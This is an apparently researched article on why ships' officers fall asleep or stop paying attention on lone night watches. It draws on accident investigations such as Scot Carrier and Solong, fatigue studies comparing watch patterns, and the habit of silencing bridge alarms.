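Prosecutors charged both men under Norway's ship safety law in the summer of 2026. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kaptein og navigatør tiltalt etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reported that the captain was accused of switching the alarm off. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* quotes him as saying in court that he had been busy with a problem over the ship's cargo and draught and forgot to turn the alarm on, both at departure and again at the handover.

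The captain pleaded guilty. On 21 August 2026 the Sunnmøre District Court gave him a suspended sentence of 30 days; the prosecution had asked for 45. The court found that he had been inattentive rather than consciously careless or indifferent, but that leaving the alarm off and taking away the key was an indefensible departure from safe navigation. The second officer admits that he slept but denies negligence. In August, Levold expected the second officer's case to reach court during the autumn.

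The captain's lawyer argued that, because of the ship's speed, the accident could have happened even with the alarm on. Whether that is right depends on when the second officer fell asleep. A watch alarm starts to warn 3 to 12 minutes after a reset, and at 16 knots a ship covers 1.5 to 6 km in that time. If he fell asleep in the last ten minutes or so before the impact, the argument may be right. If he was already asleep when he missed the turn, and the turn was much earlier than that, an alarm would probably have woken him or the captain in time.

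When he fell asleep also affects whether he needed a lookout with him. According to an unconfirmed post in a seafarers' forum thread, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, the ship grounded in clear weather and full daylight, and the lookout went off watch at 0420. If this is correct, NCL Salten may be a rare case in which the officer who fell asleep was allowed to be alone, provided that someone had made the assessment the rules require.

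### Short sleeps close to land

Watchkeepers also fall asleep on ferries and in daylight. The ferry Alfred ran aground off the north coast of Scotland in the early afternoon of 5 July 2022, injuring 41 people. MAIB concluded that the master had been asleep for about 70 seconds.

At 15 knots, for example, a ship covers about 540 metres in 70 seconds. In open water, such a short sleep would be harmless, and the master might not even have realised that he had slept. He would wake long before a watch alarm gave its first warning, since the shortest permitted delay is three minutes. The remaining protection is a second person on the bridge watching the ship's course, or a route further from the shore.

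Small vessels often work in such waters. The master of Fiordland Navigator, a passenger vessel that ran aground in New Zealand in January 2024, was also in sole charge. After the loss of Crystal Stream in Loch Fyne in 2025, MAIB warned fishing crews about a situation in which the watchkeeper was in sole charge.

### Comparing the cargo ships

The table sets out the five cargo ships whose officers were certainly asleep. Times are those used on board or in the investigation.

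| Ship | Watch | Length of sleep | Lookout | Watch alarm | How the sleep ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danio, 2013 | 2300–0500, six on and six off | Probably about 3½ hours, until 0330 | Never used | Off | Grounding |
| BBC Marmara, 2021 | 0000–0400, four on and eight off | At least 44 minutes, until 0332 | On paper only | Off | Grounding |
| Emma Janneke, 2022 | Master's evening watch | At least 1½ hours, late evening | Not used | Off | Third officer arrived for the next watch |
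| Kairit, 2024 | 0000–0700, two watchkeepers | About an hour, until 0650 | Sent on rounds at 0540 | Off | Master arrived for the next watch |
| NCL Salten, 2025 | From 0000, still on watch at 0506 | Unknown, until 0506 | None on the bridge | Off, key removed | Grounding |

All five ships had a watch alarm, but it was off, so none of these cases shows an alarm failing to wake somebody. The cases also don't show that alarms are off on most ships, because when an alarm wakes an officer in time there is usually no accident to investigate. Radio and phone calls from people ashore failed to wake the officer on both ships where they were tried.

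How long the officer slept had little to do with how much harm followed. The master of Emma Janneke slept for at least 90 minutes in one of the world's busiest straits and hit nothing, while 41 people were injured on Alfred after its watchkeeper slept for 70 seconds. The distance to land on the ship's existing heading mattered more, as did whether a colleague happened to be due on the bridge before the ship got there.

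The officers also had different reasons for being sleepy. Danio's chief officer had weeks of broken sleep behind him, and BBC Marmara's second officer had been drinking. The reason is less clear for Kairit's chief officer. His recorded hours of rest met the international rules, and he said he felt fresh after sleeping. MSIU had no information on how well he had slept on board, so it did not rule out longer-term fatigue. But one long day and a two-hour break may have been enough to make him sleepy.

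## Why do officers fall asleep on quiet night watches?

An officer on watch at 0300 is working when the body is most ready for sleep, often after short or broken rest. Sitting alone in the dark with the autopilot on, the officer has no active task, such as handling cargo or steering into port, that would hide much of the sleepiness for a while.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The need for sleep, which sleep researchers call sleep pressure, grows with every hour awake and shrinks during sleep. After about 22 hours awake, people perform about as badly as they would with a blood-alcohol level of 0.10%, twice the driving limit in most EU countries, according to research cited in Project Horizon's *Final Report Summary*. Project Horizon was an EU-funded experiment on ships' officers that ran from 2009 to 2012, and its summary is in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results.

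The body clock follows a cycle of about 24 hours, separately from sleep pressure. It keeps people alert through the day and evening even as sleep pressure builds, and reaches its low in the small hours. Many people also have a smaller dip after lunch. The Horizon summary is inconsistent on that dip, listing the afternoon among the times when officers were most tired but also reporting that alertness peaked between 1400 and 1800. The night low is much clearer, with sleepiness highest between 0400 and 0800. The Japanese dozing accidents were also concentrated at night, but the master of the ferry Alfred fell asleep in the early afternoon.

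In its simplest form, the standard model of alertness adds the two influences together:

alertness = *S* + *C*

*S* is high after a full sleep and falls with time awake. *C* rises and falls with the time of day. Officers can often stay awake when only one of the two is low, such as when they are rested before dawn or tired in the afternoon, but both are low for a tired officer before dawn. Both were probably low when Kairit's chief officer fell asleep.

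The body clock also affects how well an officer can sleep during time off, so two rest periods of equal length can produce very different amounts of sleep. In Horizon, officers who came off watch at 0400 went to bed after 42 minutes on average. Those who came off at noon took 225 minutes, and few of them slept at all. Research on US Navy watches in *The Sleep Regularity Index* is also based on the premise that the value of a rest period for sleep depends on when it falls.

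Conditions on board also disrupt the sleep that officers do get. *Sleep Architecture and Sleep-Related Breathing Disorders of Seafarers on Board Merchant Ships* cites a study by Matsangas and Shattuck in which 91.6% of seafarers had their sleep disturbed by their surroundings, such as noise, temperature, light or the ship's motion. It also cites Oldenburg and Jensen, who found that watchkeepers were asleep for only 67.9% of their time in bed.

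Some people also sleep badly for reasons unrelated to the ship. The skipper of the Norwegian fishing vessel Stian-Andre, which sank in October 2020, fell asleep, probably because of too little sleep, the time of day and insomnia, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's account of the official investigation.

### How a quiet bridge exposes sleepiness

Activity can hide sleepiness without reducing the need for sleep. Horizon found that officers became more alert when they went on watch, and attributed this to starting work and being around other people. The effect wore off, and on 6/6 watches (six hours on, six off) average sleepiness rose from 3.7 after the first hour to 5.1 at the end, on a nine-point scale.

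Officers seemed to stay awake longer when they had more to do. At one of Horizon's two sites, none of the bridge officers fell asleep between 0600 and 1200. The researchers thought this might be because half of the officers spent part of that watch loading and unloading cargo in a simulator.

The Norwegian Maritime Authority lists fading daylight, monotonous tasks and poor air on the bridge among the causes in its accident reports. A warm room and a comfortable chair also make it easier for someone who is already sleepy to drop off. Horizon's researchers suggested discouraging the use of chairs on night watches.

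None of these sources measures how much difference the chair or the warmth makes. The Japanese finding that most dozing watchkeepers were seated is hard to interpret without knowing how often alert watchkeepers sit down. Horizon partly tested the effect of darkness, because the engine control room stayed lit at night while the bridge went dark. Sleepiness did not differ significantly between the two. The jobs also differed, but the result suggests that brighter lights alone would not keep a tired officer awake.

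### How much sleep fits into six hours?

An officer who keeps watch from midnight to 0600 and from noon to 1800 has six hours off after each watch, but does not sleep for all of it. Horizon's officers took about 50 minutes on average to fall asleep after a night watch, including time spent washing, eating and winding down. After late afternoon and evening watches, they took closer to 100 minutes.

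The officer must also wake up early enough to wash, dress, eat and take over the watch on time. Warsash Maritime Academy's *Investigation of the 8-hours on/8-hours off Seafarer Watch Keeping System* (2016) uses a computer model in which seafarers wake 45 minutes before they are due on watch. With that allowance, the calculation is:

| | Off 0600–1200 | Off 1800–0000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest period | 6 h 00 min | 6 h 00 min |
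| Delay before sleep | −50 min | −1 h 40 min |
| Waking, washing, meal and handover | −45 min | −45 min |
| Longest possible sleep | 4 h 25 min | 3 h 35 min |
| If two hours of other work also fall in this period | 2 h 25 min | 1 h 35 min |

The two longest possible sleeps on this schedule add up to eight hours, but few people could sleep that much. The Warsash model accounts for the body clock and predicts that an average sleeper would get 4 hours 19 minutes in the morning but only 1 hour 10 minutes in the evening, when most people find it hard to fall asleep. The total is about five and a half hours a day.

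Horizon's officers on 6/6 watches slept an average of 162 minutes in each rest period, or 5 hours 24 minutes a day. The model's agreement with these figures is weaker evidence of its accuracy because the researchers used Horizon's data to adapt it to ships.

Poor sleep reduces the total further. An officer who is in bed for 4 hours 25 minutes but asleep for only 67.9% of that time, as in Oldenburg and Jensen's study, would get three hours of sleep. Most of the dredger crews in the Warsash study slept for at least 85% of their time in bed, which would give at least 3 hours 45 minutes. Even the laboratory version of 6/6 in *Changes in higher order cognitive function between four watch keeping schedules* allowed only four hours for sleep in one rest period and two and a half in the other.

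On two-watch ships, two hours of cargo work or paperwork during a port call take up a third of the rest period but almost half of the possible sleep, as the table's last row shows. Port work can also move sleep to an unfamiliar time.

The Nautical Institute's *6 On/6 Off watchkeeping = fatigue* (2013) summarises an MAIB investigation of a small cargo ship whose officer normally kept watch from midnight to 0600. In port, the schedule required him to sleep at night and work through the morning, when he usually slept. He had more than four hours' rest before his next midnight watch and seemed well. Within an hour of taking over, he failed to make a radio call that the master had just reminded him about. He then fell asleep, and the ship ran aground at 11.5 knots after more than an hour with nobody in control. He was still asleep when the master reached the bridge.

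MAIB attributed this to too little stimulation and probable fatigue after the change of routine. The Nautical Institute argues that ships should not use the 6/6 watch pattern (six hours on, six hours off) because it never allows enough continuous rest.

### Project Horizon

Horizon tested the two main watch patterns on 90 experienced deck and engineer officers, 87 men and three women, all healthy and without sleep disorders. Each spent seven days on a simulated coastal tanker voyage around the English Channel and the North Sea, with port calls and passing traffic. They lived in cabins and could have up to four cups of coffee a day but no alcohol.

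The officers worked in teams of ten. At Warsash Maritime Academy in England, two bridge teams and two engine-room teams kept 6/6. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, all the officers worked on the bridge, with three teams on 4/8 and two on 6/6. The staff reset the simulator at each change of watch, so the next officer faced the same stretch of the voyage. Instructors played the master at handovers to hide the reset. Otherwise, they stepped in only to prevent a collision or grounding.

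The officers rated their sleepiness every hour on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Before and after each watch, they took a five-minute reaction-time test. On some watches they wore electrodes that recorded their brain activity. The researchers counted an officer as having slept on watch if the recording showed at least 20 seconds of stage 1 sleep, the lightest stage.

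The officers at Chalmers also had to work through one rest period, as they might during a port call. The table shows the results from Chalmers, the only site that compared the two patterns.

| Measure | 4/8 | 6/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sleepiness on watch (1–9) | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Average sleep per rest period | 211 minutes | 162 minutes |
| Asleep at some point on the watch starting at midnight | 40% | 44% |
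| Sleepiness on a comparison watch, then after a lost rest period | 4.2, then 6.5 | 4.6, then 6.7 |
| Reaction time on a comparison watch, then after a lost rest period | 283 ms, then 306 ms | 289 ms, then 339 ms |

The officers on 6/6 slept about an hour and 40 minutes less per day than those on 4/8, but they rated themselves only 0.7 of a point sleepier, and both averages were close to the middle of the scale. Losing one rest period, as can happen on a busy day in port, added more than two points on the next watch under either pattern, about three times the difference between 4/8 and 6/6.

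More officers fell asleep under 6/6 overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. With teams of ten, 40% and 44% are practically the same. The 6/6 night watch was also two hours longer, which gave officers more time to have a 20-second sleep. Reaction times and lapses did not differ between the patterns either.

The officers' work showed no consistent pattern. Those on 4/8 watches were slightly better at plotting positions, while those on 6/6 did better at one detection task. At Warsash, compliance with the collision rules did not change significantly over the week.

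The two sites also had very different results for the same schedule. At Chalmers, more than 40% of the officers on 6/6 fell asleep on the night watch. On the Warsash bridge, the highest share on any watch was just over 20%, or two officers, on the evening watch. The Chalmers figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many officers doze off on real ships.

Horizon is much stronger evidence that the hour matters. Among the officers on 4/8, 40% slept on the watch that began at midnight and none on the watch from noon to 1600, with the same equipment and a similar task. Officers also differed a good deal from one another. About half of those on 6/6 fell asleep on at least one recorded watch, and the researchers found nothing that clearly predicted who would.

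Officers may be sleepier in a simulator than on a ship, because dozing off there endangers no one. They may also be less sleepy, because no rolling, vibration or engine noise disturbs their rest and they know people are watching them. Horizon's researchers called for the experiment to be repeated at sea.

### Watch patterns on working ships

The Warsash study compared 6/6 watches (six hours on, six off) with 8/8 watches (eight on, eight off) on five dredgers in 2016. Of the 39 crew members who took part, 28 worked both patterns for three weeks each, with leave in between. Half started with one pattern and half with the other. Comparing each person's results under the two patterns removes the effect of differences between individuals.

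Both patterns require the same weekly hours on watch, so this comparison isolates the effect of broken sleep better than Horizon, where officers on 6/6 also worked longer than those on 4/8.

Average sleepiness was 4.01 under 6/6 and 3.22 under 8/8, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Under 6/6, 9.3% of ratings were 7 or more, the level at which brief involuntary sleeps become likely, compared with 3.0% under 8/8. The crews also reported better sleep under 8/8. These results suggest that dividing rest into shorter periods makes people sleepier even when their total hours stay the same.

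The result is somewhat less reliable because the crews knew which pattern they were on, and the researchers suspected that some wanted 8/8 to look good. Bad weather and repairs also repeatedly put the crews on day work, which probably narrowed the gap.

Wrist monitors recorded an average of 324 minutes per sleep under 8/8 and 256 under 6/6. But 8/8 allows only three rest periods every two days, while 6/6 allows four, so the longer sleeps do not necessarily add up to more sleep per day.

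The crews reported far less sleepiness at night than the model predicted. It predicted that an average sleeper would have a sleepiness of 7 or more for 71% of the watch from midnight to 0600, but only 8.4% of the crews' ratings on that watch were that high. Dredging may have kept the crews busy enough to hide their sleepiness. They may also have underrated it, or skipped the form when they were sleepiest. If activity explains most of the gap, the same people might have struggled much more to stay awake on a quiet coastal passage.

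Most other studies also link 6/6 to more sleepiness on duty than 4/8. *Fatigue in the ferry industry and its relation to roster patterns* (Sjörs Dahlman, Ahlström and colleagues, 2025) cites Härmä and colleagues (2008) and Lützhöft and colleagues (2010) among them.

However, *A Survey Exploring How Watch Officers Manage Effects of Sleep Restrictions*, which covered roughly 180 officers, found no significant link between sleepiness and the watch system, age, experience or voyage length. The only significant factor was whether officers could get enough sleep. A watch pattern could still affect sleepiness by limiting sleep, but the survey cannot establish this because the same tired officers reported both their sleep and their sleepiness.

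In their own study, Sjörs Dahlman and colleagues followed 63 workers on UK ferries, where 4/8 and 6/6 schedules are uncommon. The workers rated their sleepiness at 7 or higher on 27% of their shifts. Those on 12-hour split shifts, typically two six-hour blocks with a four-hour break, slept least, which fits the dredger result. People who worked both days and nights slept less before night shifts and were sleepier during them, but both differences were small. The study had only about a 15% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between groups, so its many null results are weak evidence of no difference.

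Officers are probably sleepier on 6/6 watches (six hours on, six hours off) than on patterns with longer rest periods, by somewhat less than one point on a nine-point scale. Nobody has shown how many groundings that difference causes.

### How many officers admit to sleeping on watch?

Surveys can capture dozing that never leads to an accident. CORDIS cites Cardiff University research, published in 2006, in which as many as one in four watchkeepers said they had fallen asleep on watch. It also cites a Swedish survey from 2008 and 2010, in which about 70% of officers said they had nodded off at least once in their careers. In the survey of roughly 180 officers, 29% had fallen asleep on watch, and 39.9% had struggled to stay awake at least occasionally in the previous two years.

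The wording of the question probably explains much of this range. "Nodding off" sounds milder than "falling asleep", and officers have more opportunities to do either over a whole career than in a year. Sjörs Dahlman and colleagues cite two ferry surveys that differ in the same way. In one from 1992, 43% of masters, mates and pilots reported having fallen asleep at work, while in one from 2024, 18% of ferry workers reported doing so in the previous 12 months.

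Officers who worry about fatigue may be more likely to answer such surveys, which would raise the figures. But some officers may not admit to sleeping on watch for fear of losing their jobs, which would lower them. The published figures also don't show whether the officers were alone, how long they slept or how close the ship was to land.

Even the highest survey figure looks low compared with Horizon's results. If an officer kept 100 night watches a year and fell asleep on 44% of them, the Chalmers rate for 6/6, that would be 44 watches a year, and after a few years almost every officer would have a sleep to report. Some officers may be hiding it, but many probably don't know they slept. People often fail to notice a sleep of 20 seconds, and someone who wakes up with the ship still on course has no reason to think anything happened. The surveys probably count the longer sleeps, which are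 also more likely to cause a grounding.

### Strain and leaving the job

Long weeks on 6/6 might also wear officers down in ways that sleepiness ratings don't measure, but the evidence is thin. In Horizon, officers on 6/6 felt more worn out than those on 4/8 and thought their rest was less sufficient, but their stress ratings did not differ significantly. At Warsash, the deck officers became more irritable, tense and anxious over the seven days. The dredger crews reported slightly more stress under 6/6 than under 8/8 (2.9 against 2.5 out of nine) and more fatigue (3.4 against 2.8).

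Rank seems to matter too. Project MARTHA, a later three-year study that shares its name with Horizon's fatigue software, found that masters worked longer weeks than the rest of the crew. More masters than third officers also reported higher fatigue at the end of a voyage (University of Southampton, *Three-year study lifts the lid on seafarer fatigue*, 2017). On the UK ferries, bridge crew reported more stress than almost every other group, though the service crew had the heaviest workload.

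Horizon, the dredger study and the ferry study did not measure whether officers on two-watch ships burn out more often or are more likely to leave. CORDIS describes shorter hours as critical to recruiting and keeping skilled officers, which is plausible, but it gives no figures on departures. There is a similar gap on isolation, which Horizon lists with boredom as a subject for future research at sea. A useful study would follow officers from the same company on two-watch and three-watch ships for several years and record who left.

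### Is it the night, the workload or the monitoring?

Officers who fall asleep on watch have usually been working at night and monitoring a ship that steers itself, often after a port call and sometimes after months aboard. Part of their tiredness comes from living on a ship. In Oldenburg and Jensen's study, day workers slept only 5.8 hours and watchkeepers 5.5, so standing watches explains little of the watchkeepers' lack of sleep.

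The effects of night and lost rest are the easiest to isolate because Horizon varied both while keeping the bridge task much the same. None of the officers on the 4/8 schedule fell asleep while monitoring a quiet bridge between noon and 1600, but four out of ten did when doing the same job after midnight. Losing a rest period made sleep on watch more common in almost every team. Monotony alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of these accidents.

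The effect of spending months aboard is much less certain. Sleepiness among the Warsash deck officers rose from 3.1 on the first day to 4.3 on the fifth and sixth, but a week is too short to show what happens over a contract of several months. The ferry workers who spent eight weeks aboard slept less than those on shorter rosters, but those who worked two weeks on and two weeks off reported the most sleepy shifts.

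The effect of monitoring is the hardest to separate from the other causes. None of these studies compared equally tired officers working the same night hours, with half steering by hand or doing other active work and half watching an autopilot. The closest evidence is that no officers slept on the Warsash morning watch, when half the bridge officers had cargo to handle, and that sleepiness ratings were low on the dredgers. Both findings suggest that active work helps tired people stay awake, but the Warsash officers were working in daylight, and the dredger crews were rating themselves.

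## Why do lone watchkeepers who are awake miss ships and land?

Few of the collisions that Akhtar and Utne studied happened because an officer was asleep. In most, an officer who was awake either did not notice the other ship or noticed it but did too little to avoid it.

### Three explanations for fading attention

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to respond to occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and researchers still dispute its cause.

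One explanation is that watching for something that rarely appears takes continuous effort, which uses up a limited capacity for attention faster than it can recover. If so, officers should perform worst late in a watch, and they should miss more when they have more to monitor.

Another explanation is under-stimulation. A quiet bridge gives officers too little to think about, so their minds wander or they find something more interesting to do. If so, lapses could begin soon after an officer takes over, and some extra work should help officers stay attentive.

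A third treats neglect as a response to experience. Looking up is worth the effort if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that this look reveals a danger, *L* is the harm that the officer could then prevent, and *c* is the effort of looking. *L* may be enormous, but officers judge *p* largely from experience, and after thousands of looks at an empty sea they will think it tiny. They may also give too little weight to harm suffered by people on other ships. If this is right, officers should look more when somebody checks what they have seen, even if the watch is just as long and dull.

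In a laboratory, researchers can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time, such as how often the signals appear. They can also count false alarms, which help show whether people have stopped seeing the signals or have only become less willing to report them. On a ship, nobody records how often an officer looks out of the window and sees nothing, so accident investigators have to infer whether the officer was paying attention from what they touched and said.

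### Scot Carrier and Karin Høj

MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the collision* (2023) describes one inattentive watch almost minute by minute. Scot Carrier, a 90-metre cargo ship, was taking timber from Latvia to Scotland. Its voyage data recorder captured the sound on the bridge and the radar and chart displays.

The second officer took over at 2313 on 12 December 2021, after several beers and about two hours' sleep. He was alone, and early in the watch he listened to music and watched a video on and off on his tablet. At 0154 he sat down in a bridge chair and began talking to strangers on a video chat site.

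Four minutes later, Scot Carrier entered a traffic separation scheme between Sweden and the Danish island of Bornholm. Karin Høj, a 55-metre barge with two men aboard, was 7.7 nautical miles ahead, going the same way at about half the speed. The second officer switched on the bridge lights, and later the searchlight, to show people his surroundings. The recorder shows that he did not use the radar or ECDIS to examine any other vessel.

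He still turned at the planned point. At 0321 he told the person he was chatting to that he needed to alter course, and changed the autopilot from 220° to 270°. Karin Høj was 0.82 nautical miles (1.5 km) away at that moment, and the turn put the two vessels on a collision course.

At 0326:35 the second officer saw a light off the bow. By then the barge was about 225 metres away, and his ship needed 600 metres to stop. They collided 50 seconds later. The barge, Karin Høj, capsized, and both men died. The second officer went back to full speed and his planned course. He did not call the master until about 17 minutes after the collision, when the Swedish coastguard was already questioning him by radio.

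Scot Carrier hit the barge because its officer made his turn on time without checking what was there. At 0303 the ship's equipment had calculated that the vessels would pass 0.88 nautical miles apart on their existing courses, so they would probably not have collided if the officer had been asleep and had not turned. Danio, by contrast, ran aground because its officer missed a turn.

The barge Karin Høj is poor evidence of inattention. Nobody knows what its watchkeeper was doing, because it had no voyage recorder and nobody aboard survived. The two men had probably been alternating six-hour watches, which left neither free to act as lookout. Equipment and a bookcase blocked part of the view, and an earlier crew had stuck tinted car film on the rear windows. The watchkeeper also had little reason to expect an overtaking ship to turn towards him, and barely three minutes to react when it did.

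Even on Scot Carrier, the tablet may not be the whole explanation, because MAIB thought that alcohol might also have contributed. More than five hours after the collision, the second officer's blood alcohol was 0.042%, just under the British limit of 0.05% and about twice the Swedish limit. It was presumably higher during the watch. The bright screen would also have spoiled his night vision.

### Priscilla

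One night in July 2018, the officer alone on the bridge of Priscilla was watching videos on his phone and did not notice for about two hours that the ship was drifting off its route. He noticed in time to correct the mistake, but the course he chose to get back on track led straight towards the Pentland Skerries, a group of rocky islands off the north of Scotland.

MAIB attributes the grounding to the videos, though he may also have slept for part of the time. Two radio warnings from shore did not prevent it, and he had not set up the electronic chart to warn of dangers ahead. A warning can get an officer's attention back without restoring knowledge of the ship's surroundings. An officer who looks up after two hours may see at once that the ship is off course, but still has to work out where the rocks are and which way is safe. Automation researchers call such a person "out of the loop".

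### Solong and Stena Immaculate

The container ship Solong was on a regular run from Grangemouth, Scotland, to Rotterdam, on a route it had used before, when it hit an anchored tanker in daylight. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025), the master handed over the watch shortly before 2300 on 9 March 2025, went to bed, and returned at 0700 as the lone watchkeeper.

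At 0947 Solong struck the side of the tanker Stena Immaculate at about 16 knots. The tanker's cargo of jet fuel caught fire. Mark Pernia, an able seaman working near Solong's bow, died.

MAIB found that neither ship had a dedicated lookout. According to gCaptain, the tanker's manager, Crowley, replied that different watch rules apply at anchor and that the ship had followed them. A lookout on the tanker might have raised the alarm, but an anchored ship could hardly have moved out of the way in time.

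MAIB and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) give conflicting accounts of the visibility. MAIB describes it as patchy, with reports ranging from 0.25 to 2 nautical miles. At 16 knots, that would have given the master between about one minute and seven and a half minutes to see the tanker. The CPS describes the visibility as clear. Its *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026) says the tanker was visible to the naked eye for 12 minutes, which implies a range of 3.2 nautical miles. Both accounts could be right if the fog was in patches. In the conditions MAIB describes, though, it is hard to see how anyone could have judged it safe for the master to be the only lookout.

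Radar works in fog, and Solong's had picked up the tanker by about 0910, 37 minutes before the collision.

In February 2026 a jury convicted the master, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. The verdict establishes that his gross negligence caused Pernia's death. It does not establish what he was doing on the bridge, on which the two sides had given the jury very different accounts:

- Motin said that he had seen the tanker and planned to turn one mile from it. He then pressed the wrong steering button, he said, and believed that the steering had failed.
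- The prosecution's main argument was that he had not kept a proper watch and did not know the tanker was there.

Before sentencing Motin to six years in prison, the judge had to choose between these accounts. Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, thought it more likely that Motin had kept no proper lookout from about 0900 and did not notice the tanker until impact or just before. After the collision, Motin did almost nothing for a minute. What he then told his chief engineer suggested that he had seen the tanker only at the last moment, and he did not tell his crew of any steering problem. The judge's finding is about what probably happened, which is a lower standard of proof than the jury had to apply to the charge.

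The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with Motin for 20 to 30 minutes of the period when, in Baker's view, he was not looking, so he was presumably awake for that time. Neither visitor was acting as a lookout, and their presence evidently did not prompt him to look. The ruling does not mention sleep or describe what he did after they left.

Motin also routinely sailed with the watch alarm off, but Baker did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. An officer who is awake can keep resetting a watch alarm without looking outside. MAIB appears not to have published its final report yet, and it warned in its interim report that new evidence could change the account.

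### Commodore Goodwill and L'Ecume II

On 8 December 2022 the freight ferry Commodore Goodwill hit and sank L'Ecume II, a fishing boat from Jersey, killing its crew of three. The ferry's officer had seen the boat and thought small changes of course would be enough to pass it. The lookout, who had been sent to breakfast, was back on the bridge with him.

The Bahamas Maritime Authority (BMA) investigated because the ferry flew the Bahamian flag. *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* (Davies, 2026) reports that the BMA found the lookout was "not sufficiently integrated into the bridge team". Island FM reports that the lookout had orders to do checks for arrival in port, and that the officer was also concentrating on the arrival checklist.

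L'Ecume II also changed course about two minutes before the collision, 36 seconds after the ferry last did. BMA could not explain why, as the skipper was probably below deck dealing with an electrical fault. Neither vessel used sound signals to indicate what it was doing. A Jersey court later jailed the ferry's officer for 20 months for conduct endangering ships or people, but the jury could not agree on the manslaughter charges against him.

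The ferry's crew had recently started working eight hours on and eight hours off. On this schedule, any 24-hour period that begins with a watch contains 16 hours of work and eight of rest, two short of the international minimum of ten. The dredger crews in the Warsash study nevertheless found this pattern less tiring than six hours on and six off.

Davies reports an estimate by the Bahamas Maritime Authority (BMA) that the crew were 5.3 times more likely than normal to have a lapse in attention, but doesn't explain how the BMA calculated it. The figure probably comes from a computer model, since the BMA's *Commodore Goodwill v L’Ecume II* (2026) describes fatigue modelling tools as a way to identify such risks. Some of these models express the chance of a lapse as a multiple of a well-rested person's chance.

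If BMA used such a model, the figure is an estimate for an average person on that schedule, not a measurement of this officer. A multiple also doesn't show how common lapses are. For example, if a rested officer lapsed in one minute out of every 500, a tired one would lapse in about one minute out of 94.

The multiplier for lapses in attention fits this accident poorly in any case, because the officer noticed the boat but misjudged how closely he would pass it. BMA's fatigue study treats the misjudgement, and his focus on the checklist, as signs of tiredness. That is plausible, but rested officers also misjudge distances, and the multiplier does not measure how much more likely fatigue makes a misjudgement.

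### Why officers silence chart alarms

Scot Carrier's AIS classed Karin Høj as a dangerous target 24 minutes before the collision. No alarm sounded, because the ship's officers routinely disabled the AIS, radar and chart look-ahead alarms, which they found distracting.

MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, studied how officers use ECDIS and found the same habit on many ships. Most officers disabled the automatic warnings or ignored them. All the users valued seeing the ship's position in real time but had much less use for the warnings, according to a joint statement by the two chief inspectors quoted in MAIB's Scot Carrier report. Most of the warning functions were hard to use and not precise enough for the confined waters where ships take a pilot. They also produced so many false alarms that officers lost confidence in them. Many officers had a limited understanding of the system.

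Officers quickly lose trust in an alarm that often sounds falsely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a real danger comes up once in 500 hours and the alarm always catches it, but the alarm also sounds falsely four times an hour. Only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real, and an officer would soon learn to silence the alarm without looking.

The Bahamas Maritime Authority places more of the responsibility on crews. Its Commodore Goodwill report comments, "If alarms need to be muted as standard, they are not being used correctly." Officers can change many of the alarm limits. An alarm set to warn of any ship passing within a mile may be useful in open sea, but in a traffic lane it could sound for almost every ship that Scot Carrier overtook. Somebody has to adjust the limits each time the ship enters a different kind of water, so the alarms work best for an officer who is already paying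 attention.

An alarm can be useful even when an officer would call it false. When Scot Carrier's AIS flagged the barge, the two vessels were not on course to collide, but an audible alarm could have alerted the second officer to the barge 18 minutes before he turned towards it.

### Which explanation fits the accidents?

Scot Carrier's second officer was watching videos early in his watch, so hours of monitoring probably hadn't worn out his attention. The neglect explanation fits him better, because he kept making the planned turns, which were certain to matter, but stopped looking for other ships, which had probably made no difference on most of his watches. However, a bored officer might have behaved the same way, and the recorder cannot show whether the cause was neglect or boredom. Alcohol and a short sleep complicate both explanations.

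The neglect explanation fits Priscilla's officer less well, because he also stopped checking the ship's position as it headed towards land. Under-stimulation may explain why he turned to his phone, but it does not fit Commodore Goodwill's officer, who had a checklist to finish before arrival. The Solong case isn't useful evidence until somebody establishes what Motin was doing. He knew from earlier voyages that ships anchored in that area, so he had little reason to expect empty water.

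None of these accidents shows a vigilance decrement in the strict sense. Mackworth's volunteers got worse at detecting signals while still trying to, whereas an officer on a video chat site has largely stopped trying. To find a decrement at sea, researchers would have to compare what officers detect early and late in the same watch, in similar traffic.

The best remedy depends on why officers miss things. Shorter watches should help if long ones exhaust officers' attention, and more engaging work should help if officers are bored. If they neglect the lookout because looking rarely seems to matter, the best remedy may be to have a colleague or an inspector check that they are keeping one.

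### MAIB's call to rethink the job

MAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Moll, favors under-stimulation as the explanation. "Humans do not make good monitors," he wrote in the annual report for 2024 (MAIB, 2025), adding that people with too little to do will find something else to occupy them. He called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role in the digital age. He also noted, citing the ECDIS study, that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them. MAIB intends to examine that reluctance in future investigations, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025).

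Moll blamed the Scot Carrier collision on poor watchkeeping practices. In the passage that IIMS reproduces, he bases the call for a rethink on three other collisions: the one involving Solong, the one between Scot Explorer and Happy Falcon, and the one between Verity and Polesie, in which five people died. MAIB was still investigating two of the three when he wrote, so the statement is an experienced inspector's judgement, not the finding of a completed study. Marine Industry News, in *“Radical rethink needed” for role of human watchkeepers, says MAIB*, takes him to mean that people are no longer as good at the job as technology, but the words it quotes don't go that far.

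Some seafarers were unimpressed. In a forum thread, *MAIB Annual Report*, one suggested stronger coffee or electric shock collars. A more serious reply is that the rules already provide a remedy, which is a second person. Moll has made that argument himself, calling a dedicated lookout on the bridge "vital" in MAIB's *Scot Carrier and Karin Høj report published*.

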